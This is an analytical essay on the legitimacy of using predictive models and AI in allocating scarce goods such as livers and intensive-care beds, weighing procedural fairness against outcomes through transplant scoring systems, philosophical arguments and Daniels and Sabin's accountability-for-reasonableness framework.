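# Procedural legitimacy requirements for AI-assisted allocation of scarce goods

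## How scarce goods are allocated and what AI does in the process

An allocation system is the whole process an institution uses to decide who gets a good when there is not enough for everyone with a claim to it. It includes the rules on who may apply, any predictions about the applicants, the ranking, the offers, and the exceptions people make. Transplant services, hospitals and housing authorities all run such systems, and many use software for part of the process. The software is usually a short formula, but in a few trials it is a neural network or a group of AI agents playing the members of a hospital committee.

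These goods stay scarce even when someone is willing to pay. Organs are the clearest case. In the United States, more than 100,000 people were on the national waiting list in May 2025, while surgeons carried out 41,119 transplants from deceased donors in 2024, according to GAO's *Organ Transplantation* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. An average of 13 people die each day while waiting. More money can improve the search for donors, but it cannot guarantee a supply of livers, and nearly every country bans the sale of organs (Iran's kidney market is the well-known exception). A hospital can open more intensive-care beds given a year and a budget, but not on the night when two beds are free and four patients need one. Subsidised housing fits this description least well, because a government could build more of it, and a household that misses out may fairly complain that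 it has not. Even so, a housing officer with ten empty flats and a hundred applicants has to choose among them this month.

The political theorist Jon Elster used the term "local justice" for how individual institutions allocate particular goods. Institutions have used lotteries, queues, quotas, age and plain influence. In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, the computer scientist Das (2022) identifies three further principles from Elster's work: give the good to whoever needs it most, will do best with it, or will gain most from it. All three require facts about each claimant, and most of these facts concern the future, so they have to be predicted.

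### From the waiting list to the patient

Eligibility is decided before any ranking. In the United States, a hospital's transplant programme assesses a patient and decides whether to put them on the national list. A patient the programme turns down is never ranked for an organ, however good the ranking algorithm is.

For each person on the list, software then uses test results to estimate an outcome, such as death within three months. A rule converts the estimates into an order, and it can be more complicated than ranking people by score. In the United Kingdom, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), from the public body NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), sets the order for offering a liver from a brain-dead adult donor. Super-urgent patients come first, ranked by blood group and time since registration. Smaller groups follow, including patients with hepatoblastoma, a childhood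 liver cancer, and people who need a second organ in the same operation. Most adults are in the elective tier below, where a computer makes a random draw. With 90 per cent probability, it offers the liver to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, in order of their Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates how much survival each would gain from that liver. With 10 per cent probability, it offers the liver to patients with rarer "variant syndromes", in order of waiting time. NHSBT based the 90/10 split on the share of these syndromes among new registrations, not on a survival model.

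The patient at the top of the list receives an offer, which their transplant programme can refuse. The American computer system produces a "match run", a ranked list of patients for one particular organ, and the highest-ranked patient's programme generally has an hour to accept provisionally or refuse. If it refuses or does not respond, the next programme has 30 minutes. British centres have 45 minutes for every offer, and a centre offered a liver for a named patient may not give it to someone else.

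People can override the ranking at several points. The surgeon makes the final decision on whether to accept an organ. In Britain, livers from donors who died after their circulation stopped go to a transplant centre, which picks the recipient. In the United States, the non-profit organisations that recover organs and place them with hospitals sometimes leave the match run altogether, usually on the ground that a hard-to-place organ would otherwise go to waste. They passed over waiting patients in 19 per cent of deceased-donor transplants in 2024, about six times as often as a few years before, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. Yu (2026) found that the median position at which organisations abandoned the list for kidneys had fallen from 393 to 28, long before a kidney could be called hard to place. The federal agency that oversees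 the network reviewed the practice and, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), told the network to pause related work on a new scoring policy until it had fixed the problem. The published ranking therefore does not explain who got the organ in roughly a fifth of American deceased-donor transplants, and an audit of the algorithm alone would miss this.

### Four kinds of model

In the simplest kind of score, experts set the points by hand. The American transplant network adopted one such score, the Child-Turcotte-Pugh score, for livers in 1996. Doctors gave one to three points for each of five equally weighted signs of liver failure, for a total between 5 and 15 (Dale, Cheng and colleagues, 2024, *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*). Scores of this type are still common outside transplantation. Many protocols for rationing ventilators use the SOFA score, which measures organ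 failure from 0 to 24. American homelessness services have used the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire score, to measure vulnerability, though Das notes concerns about its validity.

A regression formula gets its weights from data. The best-known example in this field is MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, which grew out of a model for a narrower job: predicting death within three months among cirrhosis patients who had a shunt put in to relieve pressure in the liver's veins. The American network adopted MELD in 2002. In its original form the score is

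MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 6.43

where creatinine reflects kidney function, bilirubin is a pigment that a failing liver does not clear, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of creatinine adds the same 6.6 points. Values below 1 count as 1, and creatinine above 4 counts as 4, as *Comparison of Postoperative MELD‐Based Scores in Predicting Mortality After Liver Transplantation* sets out. A patient with a creatinine of 2, a bilirubin of 4 and an INR of 1.5 therefore scores 22.8, on a scale that runs from 6 to 40.

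Anyone with the blood results and a calculator can check a MELD score, which is an advantage, but it did not make the formula fair. People with less muscle produce less creatinine, so the score overestimated many women's kidney function and placed them too low on the list. A later version added sodium. The current version, MELD 3.0, took effect in July 2023. It added albumin, lowered the cap on creatinine and gave women 1.33 extra points. *Improving Liver Allocation*, from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs American allocation, explains the correction for women in the same way. MELD 3.0 is only slightly more accurate than its predecessor. If one patient dies within 90 days and another does not, it gives the higher score to the one who dies about 86.9 per cent of the time, compared with 86.2 per cent for the previous version.

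Machine-learned models can pick up more complicated patterns, but nobody can work out their results by hand. One of them, the Optimized Prediction of Mortality (OPOM), dates from 2018 and uses the same variables as MELD. In its developers' simulations, it reduced deaths in every group of patients they examined. The American network nevertheless chose MELD 3.0. Dale and colleagues report that it did so because people could verify MELD 3.0 and understand its formulation, whereas only OPOM's developers had validated OPOM. It is hard to tell how many more deaths that choice caused, if any, because the simulations compared OPOM with the older MELD rather than with MELD 3.0.

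A newer attempt is DynaMELD, a deep-learning model that also accounts for how fast a patient's results are changing. Its developers trained it on more than 53,000 American patients, then ran it in a "silent trial" on 382 people waiting in Toronto, producing scores that no one acted on. Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues (2026), in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, report that its concordance, the same measure of correct ordering, was half a per cent higher than that of MELD 3.0. They rightly add that better ordering is not evidence of a fairer allocation.

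Finally, a doctor could ask a language model whom to treat. Chatbots choosing between kidney patients decide faster and more confidently than doctors but with less nuance, according to Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026). None of the transplant services described here lets a chatbot decide. The closest system being tested is the AI committee from the same Toronto group, in which separate agents act as liver specialist, cardiologist, social worker and so on. It reviewed over 8,000 past cases and identified with 92 per cent accuracy the patients who would benefit from a transplant over one year. Several centres are now running it silently. It would assess eligibility, the stage where human committees have the most discretion and leave the least record for anyone to check.

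At the end of 2026, regression formulas rank patients for livers on both sides of the Atlantic, while the learned models and AI committees are still being tested. American kidney exchanges have used an optimiser since 2010 for a different job, arranging swaps among people whose willing donors do not match them. It searches an enormous number of possible swaps for the best set. Its designer, Tuomas Sandholm, told the symposium that people should choose the values and goals, and that AI should then achieve them as well as possible.

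### A prediction is not yet a decision

Sandholm's division of labour applies to every system above. MELD estimates how likely a patient is to die without a transplant, but that estimate alone doesn't determine who should go first. A service that wanted the most years of life from each liver might put some of the patients most likely to die last. American policymakers added the rule "most urgent first", knowing that some patients with high scores will survive for less time with the liver than people further down the list would have.

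The same national network uses other rules for other organs. It steers the best fifth of donated kidneys towards the patients with the longest predicted survival. For lungs, it introduced a score in 2005 that averaged urgency and survival after the operation. Committees for each organ chose these different rules rather than finding them in the data, and in doing so they also chose the target variable, the quantity a model is built to predict.

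*Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton et al., 2023) describes two ways to build an allocation model. Designers can specify explicit objectives, such as 70 per cent weight on urgency and 30 per cent on predicted survival, or they can train the model on past decisions by human committees. Training on past decisions avoids the need to agree on weights, but the model then reproduces whatever weights the committees used. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose who would get kidney dialysis and relied heavily on social worth, which in practice meant economic status. A model that predicted that committee's choices perfectly would have continued to favour the well-off.

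*Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers that proposed allocation algorithms and found that only about a third considered ethical issues when choosing what to optimise. In the papers on organs, the most common goal was the best outcome after transplant. That goal may well be defensible, but American liver policy pursues a different one, so a hospital that installed such a model as a technical upgrade would also be changing the policy.

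### Two beds and four patients

A small invented case makes the point with numbers. An intensive-care unit has two free beds, and four patients need one. A model estimates each patient's chance of survival with a bed and without:

| Patient | With a bed | Without a bed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| B | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| C | 59% | 20% | 39 points |
| D | 40% | 5% | 35 points |

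If the hospital ranks by survival with a bed, A and B get the beds. If it ranks by gain, B and C do. If it ranks by urgency, the first bed goes to D, who will almost certainly die without it, and B and C tie for the other. These rankings apply Das's three principles to the same predictions, and they differ even if every figure in the table is correct.

The figures would not be exact. Each patient either gets a bed or does not, so the hospital observes only one of the two outcomes the model predicts for that person. Das calls this counterfactual problem particularly difficult, even more so for the kinds of people who rarely received the service in the past. The one-point gap between B and C is far smaller than any error one should expect.

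If the aim is to save the most lives, these numbers favour ranking by gain, which yields 1.74 expected survivors out of four. Ranking by urgency yields 1.70 or 1.69, depending on how the tie is broken, and ranking by survival with a bed yields 1.65. Over a hundred such nights, ranking by survival with a bed would lose about nine more patients than ranking by gain, which is a strong argument against it. The argument against urgency is weaker, because in exchange for four or five more deaths per hundred nights, the hospital never abandons the patient in D's position. Das reports that societies often put the sickest first, even at the expense of overall outcomes, because people find it harmful to live with the thought that they might be abandoned. Neither these figures nor more accurate ones can settle whether avoiding that harm is worth four or five lives.

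Suppose the hospital still ranks patients by their chance of survival with a bed. C misses out by one percentage point, and D misses out despite being in the most danger. Both could reasonably object that a different rule would have saved them. The hospital therefore needs legitimacy, the moral standing to impose a decision on people who may reasonably disagree with it. Does that standing come from the good the decision does, from the way the hospital reached it, or only from both together?

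## Whether the process matters when the outcome is right

Patient C, who missed an intensive-care bed by one percentage point, could object in three ways. C could say the decision was unjust, because the beds went to the wrong people. C could say it was illegitimate, because the hospital had no standing to impose its rule on someone who reasonably prefers another. Or C could refuse to accept the decision, and find that many other people refuse too.

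Acceptance is the easiest of these to set apart. The sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate when people have faith in its traditions, rulers or laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts this with the normative sense, in which legitimacy is a standard that power has to meet. Weber's sense helps to explain why people obey, but it cannot answer C, since patients may believe a waiting list is fair only because nobody has told them how it works. Patient surveys measure this belief, called perceived legitimacy, rather than legitimacy itself.

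Philosophers disagree about whether an institution can be just without being legitimate. John Rawls thought that a just institution is always legitimate, although a legitimate one can be unjust. Philip Pettit tests the two separately. He considers a state just if the social order it imposes frees its citizens from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way, so a state can pass either test and fail the other. The case that matters here is a right decision that nobody had the standing to make. Rawls's view need not rule this out, because he was writing about whole institutions. A just institution presumably has fair procedures already, but a hospital that happens to pick the right patients may not.

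### Three kinds of procedural justice

The entry *Procedural justice* (2015) in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* explains that Rawls also distinguished three ways in which a procedure can relate to its outcome. In perfect procedural justice, people know what a fair outcome would be independently of the procedure, and the procedure guarantees that outcome. Rawls's example is two people sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses, so each gets at least half by their own estimate. The same is true of a housing office whose only rule is "longest wait first". If it has everyone's registration date, sorting the list by date always gives the right answer.

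In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the right outcome, but no procedure is certain to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and acquit everyone else, but no set of rules ensures that it always will. An intensive-care unit that wants to give its beds to the patients who will gain most has the same difficulty, because it has to rely on predictions, and some of them will be wrong.

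In pure procedural justice, there is no standard for the right outcome apart from the procedure itself. No particular ticket-holder ought to win a lottery, and whoever wins a properly run draw has won fairly. The same is true of a draw between two patients with equal claims to one liver. But the draw must actually be held. An official who simply picks one of the patients has not acted fairly just because a draw might have had the same result.

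Much of the argument about AI in allocation depends on whether the principle for allocating is settled. Someone who thinks it is, and that the aim is, say, the greatest gain in survival, will see an imperfect procedure whose faults are errors of prediction, and will want the most accurate model. Someone who thinks the principle is still open will see something closer to pure procedural justice, and will care more about who chose the rule and how. Actual systems have both settled and open parts. A better model could improve the British liver scheme's estimates of survival, but no model could show whether its 90/10 split between groups of patients is right.

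### The case for process

The argument that process matters in its own right has four steps:

1. An institution that refuses someone a vital good must justify the refusal to that person.
2. People reasonably disagree about which principle should decide who gets the good.
3. So no institution can show everyone that its outcome is the correct one.
4. So its authority to refuse must rest partly on how it made the decision.

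Norman Daniels and James Sabin start from a similar place in accountability for reasonableness, their framework for setting limits on health care.

A transplant service seems to have a duty to justify its refusals because of the power it holds over patients. One could object that nobody has a right to a particular liver, so the service arguably takes nothing from the people it passes over. But the philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects without their being able to do the same to you. A service that decides who gets the next liver has a great deal of this power, whether or not anyone was entitled to the organ.

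Even so, the duty to justify is not yet a reason to favour process. Rawls and Jeremy Waldron objected that utilitarians can offer a justification only to the people who gain from their calculations, and none to those who lose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Wellman answered that a state may restrict your liberty partly because this benefits others, whom you have a duty to help. A hospital that ranks patients by how much they would gain could similarly tell patient D that the bed would have raised D's chance of survival by 35 percentage points, but raised B's by 40. This may not comfort D, but it is a justification D can understand, and it is based only on outcomes.

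People disagree about principles, but only within limits. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) imagines a system for scoring tenants whose designers remove a bias it would have learned from landlords who favoured one religion. Tenants of that religion will now find it harder to get a home, but others need not take their complaint seriously, because not everyone could accept religion as a reason for housing someone. The Seattle dialysis committee's reliance on social worth probably fails for the same reason. That leaves fewer principles, such as urgency, benefit and waiting time, each of which a reasonable person could defend.

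A hospital can sometimes show everyone that an outcome is correct. Once it has adopted a formula such as MELD, patients can check that it applied the formula correctly. Sometimes every plausible rule also gives the same answer. In the case of the two beds, B does at least as well as C on survival with a bed, on gain and on urgency, so none of those three principles puts C ahead of B. But the four patients form six pairs, and the principles agree only on B and C. In each of the other five pairs, both patients can point to a principle that puts them first. The problem is therefore mostly how to choose the rule, rather than how to apply it.

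The argument is weakest where it moves from disagreement about justice to the importance of process. Bennett (2017), in *Democracy and its relationship with the market*, defends "impartial instrumentalism", which judges a political system by its tendency to make good decisions without taking sides between conceptions of justice. In practice, this means favouring systems whose decision-makers are knowledgeable and morally motivated. A transplant committee with good data and no financial interest in the result will probably make better decisions, whether justice means favouring the most urgent patients or those who would benefit most. So someone can accept that people disagree about justice and still value procedures only for their results.

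People also disagree about procedures, such as whether the committee should include patients or only clinicians. If reasonable disagreement prevents a hospital from basing its authority on outcomes, it seems to rule out procedures as a basis too. The best reply is that disagreement about procedures is narrower. A and D want opposite rules, but both want the hospital to apply whichever rule it adopts to everyone, and to use the right patient's blood results.

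David Estlund, another political philosopher, pointed out that flipping a coin is fair too. If fairness were all that mattered, the hospital could pull two of the four names out of a hat. That would yield 1.67 expected survivors a night. Over a hundred nights, that is seven fewer than ranking by gain, though two more than ranking by survival with a bed. Defenders of process reply that their procedures offer more than a coin does. Thomas Christiano argues that only democracy treats people publicly as equals, and Fabienne Peter values procedures that expose the claims behind a proposal to criticism, though criticism is also a good way to get better results.

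A hospital that picks one defensible principle over another still has to be able to explain why it got to choose and D did not. It cannot answer that its choice was the only correct one.

### The case for judging by results

In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), the philosopher Richard Arneson argues that when democratic government is legitimate, it is because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019) puts the view more bluntly, describing a regime as a tool that we should judge entirely by its consequences.

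Arneson illustrates the point with five strangers roped together high on a steep mountain, three of them experienced mountaineers and two complete novices. The novices argue that they should have an equal say because the decisions affect all five equally. Arneson thinks they have no such right, because their participation would make the decisions worse and expose the others to serious, avoidable harm. He then lowers the stakes to a gentler slope, where a mistake means broken bones or a night of extreme cold, and finds that the novices don't have even a weaker right to a say. He reaches the same conclusion when the descent takes a lifetime. The mountaineers overrule the novices for the sake of everyone else on the rope, so this is not paternalism.

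Arneson is writing about governments, but his argument applies to waiting lists with at least as much force, because the costs are easier to count. Suppose a hospital that ranks by gain can use an opaque model that always picks B and C, or an explainable one that wrongly gives C's bed to A on one night in five. Each mistake costs nine percentage points of survival, so over a hundred nights the explainable model would cost about two lives. Delay kills people as well, and a hearing for every patient whom a service passed over would outlast the liver. The people who die for the sake of a better process are patients too, and their complaint is at least as strong as C's. (The philosopher Alex John London has argued along these lines for putting accuracy before explanation in medical AI generally.)

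The comparison with the mountain fails in one important respect. All five climbers want to get down alive, and the guides know better how to do it, whereas A, B, C and D want incompatible things. A doctor can learn from experience how likely D is to survive, but that does not make the doctor an expert on whether saving a few more people is worth abandoning D. Arneson's case therefore supports leaving predictions to whichever person or model makes them best, but it gives much less support to letting that person or model choose the principle.

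His position also allows outcomes to be judged by more than the number of survivors. He leaves open what makes consequences good, and notes that an instrumentalist could include whether people relate to one another as equals. He adds that someone could think it right in itself to give two people with equal claims an equal chance, and still deny that democracy is intrinsically fair.

An instrumentalist usually has good reason to want openness anyway. Lazar cites Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that sent thousands of debt notices to people it flagged as having been overpaid benefits. A class action revealed that the scheme was averaging people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied. If officials had published the rule at the start, someone might have stopped them. To test whether openness matters for any reason besides catching mistakes, one has to imagine a case without mistakes.

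### Two services with the same list

Suppose two liver transplant services in similar countries have identical waiting lists every day, always with the right patient at the top, so the same people live and die under both. One service publishes its rule, shows patients the data it holds on them and hears challenges. The other tells patients only whether they have been allocated a liver, and nobody outside the service can find out why. Has the second service done anything wrong?

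An instrumentalist would first look for differences that the description leaves out. For example, patients of the secret service may be more anxious. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, warn that unexplained decisions could reduce trust and threaten public support for the whole transplant system. These effects, if they exist, count against the secret service. Without them, an instrumentalist has to say the two services are equally good, which many people will find hard to believe.

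Lazar imagines almost the same case, a state that uses its power for good ends but whose citizens have no way to find out whether it is acting legitimately. He thinks it nearly true by definition that such a state is not legitimate. That alone would not persuade Arneson, but Lazar also gives an argument for it. He holds that power normally needs a good purpose, legitimate procedures and proper authority. Legitimate procedures limit the powerful to what their purpose requires, make them apply known rules consistently, and let others challenge and eventually replace them. This restores some equality, because officials have power over us in a particular decision while we have power over them through the rules. But nobody can hold an official to a rule without being able to find out whether the official has broken it, so the secret service escapes that control even if it behaves well.

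Lazar thinks secrecy also undermines authority. Officials get their authority from the community's authorisation. Like consent, this authorisation counts for little if people do not know what they are agreeing to, and they must be able to withdraw it. He describes a town that uses a computer to pick a thousand litter constables at random, tells only the constables, and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. You cannot tell the constable from any other stranger, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

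He goes further and claims that people who cannot tell whether others are treating them as equals do not enjoy equality at all, which is probably too strong. Suppose the secret service opened its archive after twenty years, and families found that it had applied one fair rule to everyone. They could rightly be angry about the secrecy, but it would be odd for them to conclude that the service had treated their relatives unequally. The secrecy looks more like a separate wrong, because the service was demanding blind trust.

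Anyone who reads the thought experiment knows that the secret list is always right, but no patient in that country knows it. As Lazar points out, people who do not know how an institution decides must assume a substantial chance that it decides unreliably. Some of our unease about the secret service is surely ordinary suspicion of secret lists, which is sensible in real life but should not apply to a list we are told is always right. The case therefore gives only moderate support to the view that process matters in itself. It also supports publicity more than appeals, because no appeal can change a list that is always right, and the open service can offer an unhappy patient only the hearing itself.

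Lazar thinks that the secret service owes explanations mainly to the political community, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen could follow, and that it need not explain every decision to every patient. Where people would otherwise game the system, it can explain itself to the public's representatives instead. A service that opened its rules and records to a parliamentary committee might therefore satisfy him, even if it told D and its other patients nothing.

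Binns holds that a decision-maker is accountable only if it must give the people it decides about a justification, and may face some sanction if they find it inadequate. This leaves open whose standards the justification must meet. If the hospital's standards count, accountability becomes a formality. If the patient's count, anyone with unusual views could object to even the most accurate and ethical system. Binns's solution is public reason, an idea with roots in Rousseau and Kant that Rawls revived. It requires people who make rules for everyone to be able to justify them by principles that all reasonable people share, and not by doctrines that some of them reasonably reject. Binns applies this to factual claims as well as values, so a hospital might have to defend its reliance on a mere correlation.

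The two services use the same rule, so if public reason can justify it in one country, it can justify it in the other. The secret one still fails on Binns's account because it never offers the justification, and nobody can penalise it if the justification is bad. Public reason rules out religion and social worth as criteria, but it seems to allow both urgency and benefit, and Binns does not try to specify the shared principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists who require agreement on the substance of a decision must either define "reasonable" very narrowly or accept that little power is legitimate. They can require agreement on the procedure instead, but then a hospital still needs a fair way to choose its rule.

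The economist Amartya Sen offers a way to weigh outcomes without ignoring the process. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he argued that people's preferences may depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. Rueda and colleagues apply his related distinction to medical AI. A "culmination outcome" is the end state alone, while a "comprehensive outcome" includes the process that produced it. The two liver services have the same culmination outcome, since the same patients get the same livers, but their comprehensive outcomes differ, so someone who cares only about outcomes can still prefer the open service.

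Rueda and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for both accuracy and explainability, which is sensible but does not help a hospital that has to choose between them. Sen's distinction does not settle how much weight each should get. A hospital that keeps the explainable model in the earlier example is treating the model's openness as worth at least two lives per hundred nights. It would do better to admit this and argue for it than to treat process as having unlimited value. Arneson need not object to the distinction, because he already lets instrumentalists count equal relations among the consequences. If they do, they and their opponents disagree mainly about how much process matters.

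### An AI that is always right

Now suppose that an AI ranks the patients and never makes a mistake, which could mean that it perfectly predicts what would happen to each patient with and without a bed. For any rule based on those predictions, it would turn an imperfect procedure into a perfect one, and hardly anyone would want the hospital to do without it. But the predictions would not determine which rule to use, so five of the six pairs of patients would still be in dispute.

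The AI might also know which rule is right, assuming that one of them is. On Arneson's view, the hospital should then follow that rule, and could do so in secret if the secrecy did no harm. The philosopher Joseph Raz might well agree. On his "service conception", an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. Doctors who wanted to treat the right patient would always succeed by obeying this AI.

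The best reply is an example from Estlund, which Binns quotes. Even if the Pope has direct access to God's will, it does not follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. The Pope in this example is right, but the atheists still lack a reason they could recognise as one. A hospital that tells D only that its AI is never wrong has much the same problem. Its claim is easier to support than the Pope's when it concerns predictions, because researchers can compare those with what happens to patients. But researchers have no set of correct answers for checking the choice between urgency and benefit, so even a perfect record of prediction would give D no evidence that the AI had chosen the right principle.

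Lazar would deny that the rankings were legitimate until citizens could establish what rule the AI applied and who had authorised its use. He might still allow the hospital to use it, because he accepts that an extremely valuable goal can, in exceptional cases, override a lack of legitimacy. He also considers the objection that patients would rather have a mysterious treatment that works than a well-understood one that works less well. He replies that trials can verify a treatment, and that patients have good reason to trust doctors whose interests match their own. Allocation differs because a service dividing livers among you and a thousand others does not share your interests in the way your own doctor does, and because the counterfactual problem makes its predictions harder to verify than a treatment.

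On Sen's approach, a perfect but unexplained ranking is still a very good outcome, but it is worse than an explained one, and how much worse may vary. Rueda and colleagues would more readily tolerate an opaque system when there is enough for everyone, such as three livers for three compatible patients, than when the service must refuse someone. This seems right, although it means opacity is most acceptable where the ranking matters least.

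No hospital has such an AI, and the developer's word would not be enough to confirm that a hospital had one. Someone independent would need to see the rule, the predictions and the patients' outcomes, which is much of what Lazar wants the public to be able to establish. An instrumentalist and a defender of process will therefore usually ask a real transplant service for the same openness. They will disagree when openness leads to more deaths, as it does if the explainable model is less accurate or the liver will not last until the hearing. In those cases the instrumentalist has the better argument about how the service should apply its rule, but must still explain to D who was entitled to choose that rule.

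## Accountability for reasonableness

In the 1990s, American health insurers faced much the same question that D could ask the hospital: what gives you the right to refuse me? Many were managed care organisations, which hold down costs by controlling which treatments their members receive. Norman Daniels and James Sabin observed in a 1998 article, quoted in *Ethical Issues in Managed Care*, that refusals to seriously ill people were highly visible. *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels, 2000) adds that clinicians, patients and the public often believed that the insurers and public agencies making these decisions cared only about the "bottom line".

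Daniels is a philosopher and Sabin a psychiatrist. In the early 1990s they began studying how American health organisations set limits, and they built their framework from what they observed and from philosophy and political science, as Sabin recalls in *Accountability for Reasonableness in Tanzania* (2007). They first proposed it in *Limits to Health Care* (1997), whose subtitle refers to "the legitimacy problem for insurers".

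One solution to that problem was to rely on consumer choice. If a health plan tells customers about its performance and options, in theory anyone who buys it has accepted its limits. Daniels and Sabin (1998), in *The Ethics of Accountability in Managed Care Reform*, call this market accountability, and they proposed accountability for reasonableness because consumer choice has limits. Many Americans get whatever plan their employer buys, and hardly anyone picks insurance with a particular cancer in mind. Someone who needs a liver in Britain has even less choice because there is only one national list.

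### The four conditions

Daniels and Sabin instead set four conditions for a fair decision, which Heinrichs, in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, gives in full:

1. Publicity. The public must have access to decisions that limit care, directly or indirectly, and to the rationales for them.
2. Relevance. The rationale should aim to explain reasonably how the organisation seeks "value for money" in meeting a population's varied health needs with limited resources. It is reasonable if it appeals to evidence, reasons and principles that fair-minded people accept as relevant. Fair-minded people are those "disposed to finding mutually justifiable terms of cooperation".
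3. Revision and appeals. There must be ways to challenge decisions and resolve disputes and, more broadly, opportunities to improve policies in the light of new evidence or arguments.
4. Enforcement, which Heinrichs calls the regulative condition. Voluntary or public regulation must ensure that the organisation meets the other three.

Daniels justifies the publicity condition by arguing that nobody should have to accept a decision that affects their well-being without knowing the reasons for it. The condition covers decisions that limit care directly or indirectly. An insurer limits care directly when it declines to cover a drug, and indirectly when it pays doctors in a way that rewards them for doing less. Including indirect limits matters because patients are much less likely to notice them.

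The relevance condition comes from the social contract tradition, in which anyone who limits your freedom owes you reasons you can accept. It requires D to accept only that gain in survival is a relevant consideration, and D can still think that urgency matters more. The condition refers to "value for money" because it originated in insurance. A liver service cannot buy more livers, so here the phrase has to mean something like the good the service does with each organ.

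An appeal can correct a decision about one person, for instance when the hospital used someone else's blood results, or it can change the rule for everybody. Daniels discusses a study in which committees revised their decisions on new cardiac and cancer treatments, and the decisions became more sensitive to differences between patients. He adds that the people affected should have their own way to appeal, rather than having to wait for a committee to reconsider.

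The enforcement condition makes the other three obligatory. It is also the loosest of the four because it allows voluntary regulation. An insurer may therefore supervise itself, which will do little to reassure a patient who already distrusts it.

### From principles to a process

Daniels already had a theory of justice in health care when he turned to procedure. Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, summarises it. Health protects the range of life plans open to a person, justice requires society to protect such opportunities, and so everyone should have access to health care whether or not they can pay. This supports a universal health system, but it does not tell the system whom to treat first. Daniels named three conflicts it leaves open:

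- how much priority the sickest should get over patients who would produce a larger total benefit;
- when modest benefits to many people outweigh a large benefit to a few;
- how to weigh giving everyone a fair chance of some benefit against getting the most from the resources.

Many different answers to each rationing question look equally just from the standpoint of opportunity. Governments had the same difficulty in practice. Several countries with universal coverage set up national commissions to write principles for rationing, but according to Daniels the principles were too general and unclear to use.

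Daniels and Sabin therefore sought agreement on a procedure rather than on principles. People who want opposite principles might still agree on a fair way to choose between them, and if they do, the losers have a reason to accept a result they think is mistaken. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares this to a criminal trial, where we can accept an acquittal as legitimate because a proper court reached it by a proper procedure, even if we think the verdict was wrong.

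The comparison with courts is helpful but too generous to committees. People accept the occasional bad verdict partly because they think courts usually get it right. Nobody can check whether a committee usually strikes the right balance between urgency and benefit, so its legitimacy has to depend more on its process than a court's does.

The step also depends on the premise that people agree on fair processes more easily than on principles. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, the protocol for a study of local health bodies in England, states this premise explicitly. The premise is probably true of the four conditions in outline, since few people will argue for secret reasons or for banning appeals, but it is less clearly true of details such as who hears the appeal.

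### The framework in use

Health policymakers adopted the idea quickly. In a 2008 update, also called *Accountability for reasonableness*, Daniels and Sabin listed Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Sweden among the countries whose health systems explicitly applied it, along with parts of the American system. According to the Harvard School of Public Health, Daniels also applied it to choosing patients for a World Health Organization HIV treatment programme, and helped Mexico's health ministry design a process for adding treatments to its catastrophic insurance.

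The usual example is NICE, the body that decides which drugs the British health service must cover. NICE compares the cost of a drug with the quality-adjusted life years it produces, a measure that combines length and quality of life. As Badano described the process in 2017, NICE could still approve a drug that looked too expensive on that test if there were other reasons to do so, such as the severity of the disease or the special claims of children. The worse the drug's value for money, the stronger those reasons had to be.

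NICE decides what a health service will pay for. Choosing which of four patients gets a bed tonight is a different job, and the record there is poorer. Ramos and Forte (2021), in *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge*, checked a 2016 intensive care rule from Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine against each condition. The rule sorts patients into five priorities. Those who need life support, have a high probability of recovery and have no limits on their treatment come first, and those who are dying with no possibility of recovery come last. The rule forbids discrimination, including by age or disability, and tells each hospital to write its own protocol.

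The national rule did well on publicity, since the council published it in the official gazette, and on relevance, since it came with a statement of reasons. Courts and regional medical councils could enforce it. Ramos and Forte found no appeals mechanism for reviewing a decision about a patient. The intensive-care doctor decides, and the rule gives patients, relatives and other staff no specific way to dispute the decision, though the council can revise the rule itself.

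They nevertheless concluded that the national rule meets the conditions, which seems generous because it provides only for the half of the appeals condition that will help future patients. Hospitals must disclose their local protocols to medical staff and health managers, but the rule doesn't mention patients or their families. A Brazilian family can therefore read the general principles in the gazette but has no right under the rule to see the protocol that kept a relative out of intensive care.

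*Communication of bed allocation decisions in a critical care unit* reports that two earlier studies of intensive-care units also found faults in publicity and appeals, although one commentator thought there was incomplete evidence that more transparency would make the units fairer. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* found that the relevance condition was only partly met in Ontario's programme for reducing waiting times. The expert panels mostly used similar reasons but did not spell them out or apply them consistently, and no members of the public took part in the decisions.

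These studies show that the conditions are specific enough for an institution to fail them, but not that meeting them improves decisions or makes patients more willing to accept a refusal.

### What kind of fairness it produces

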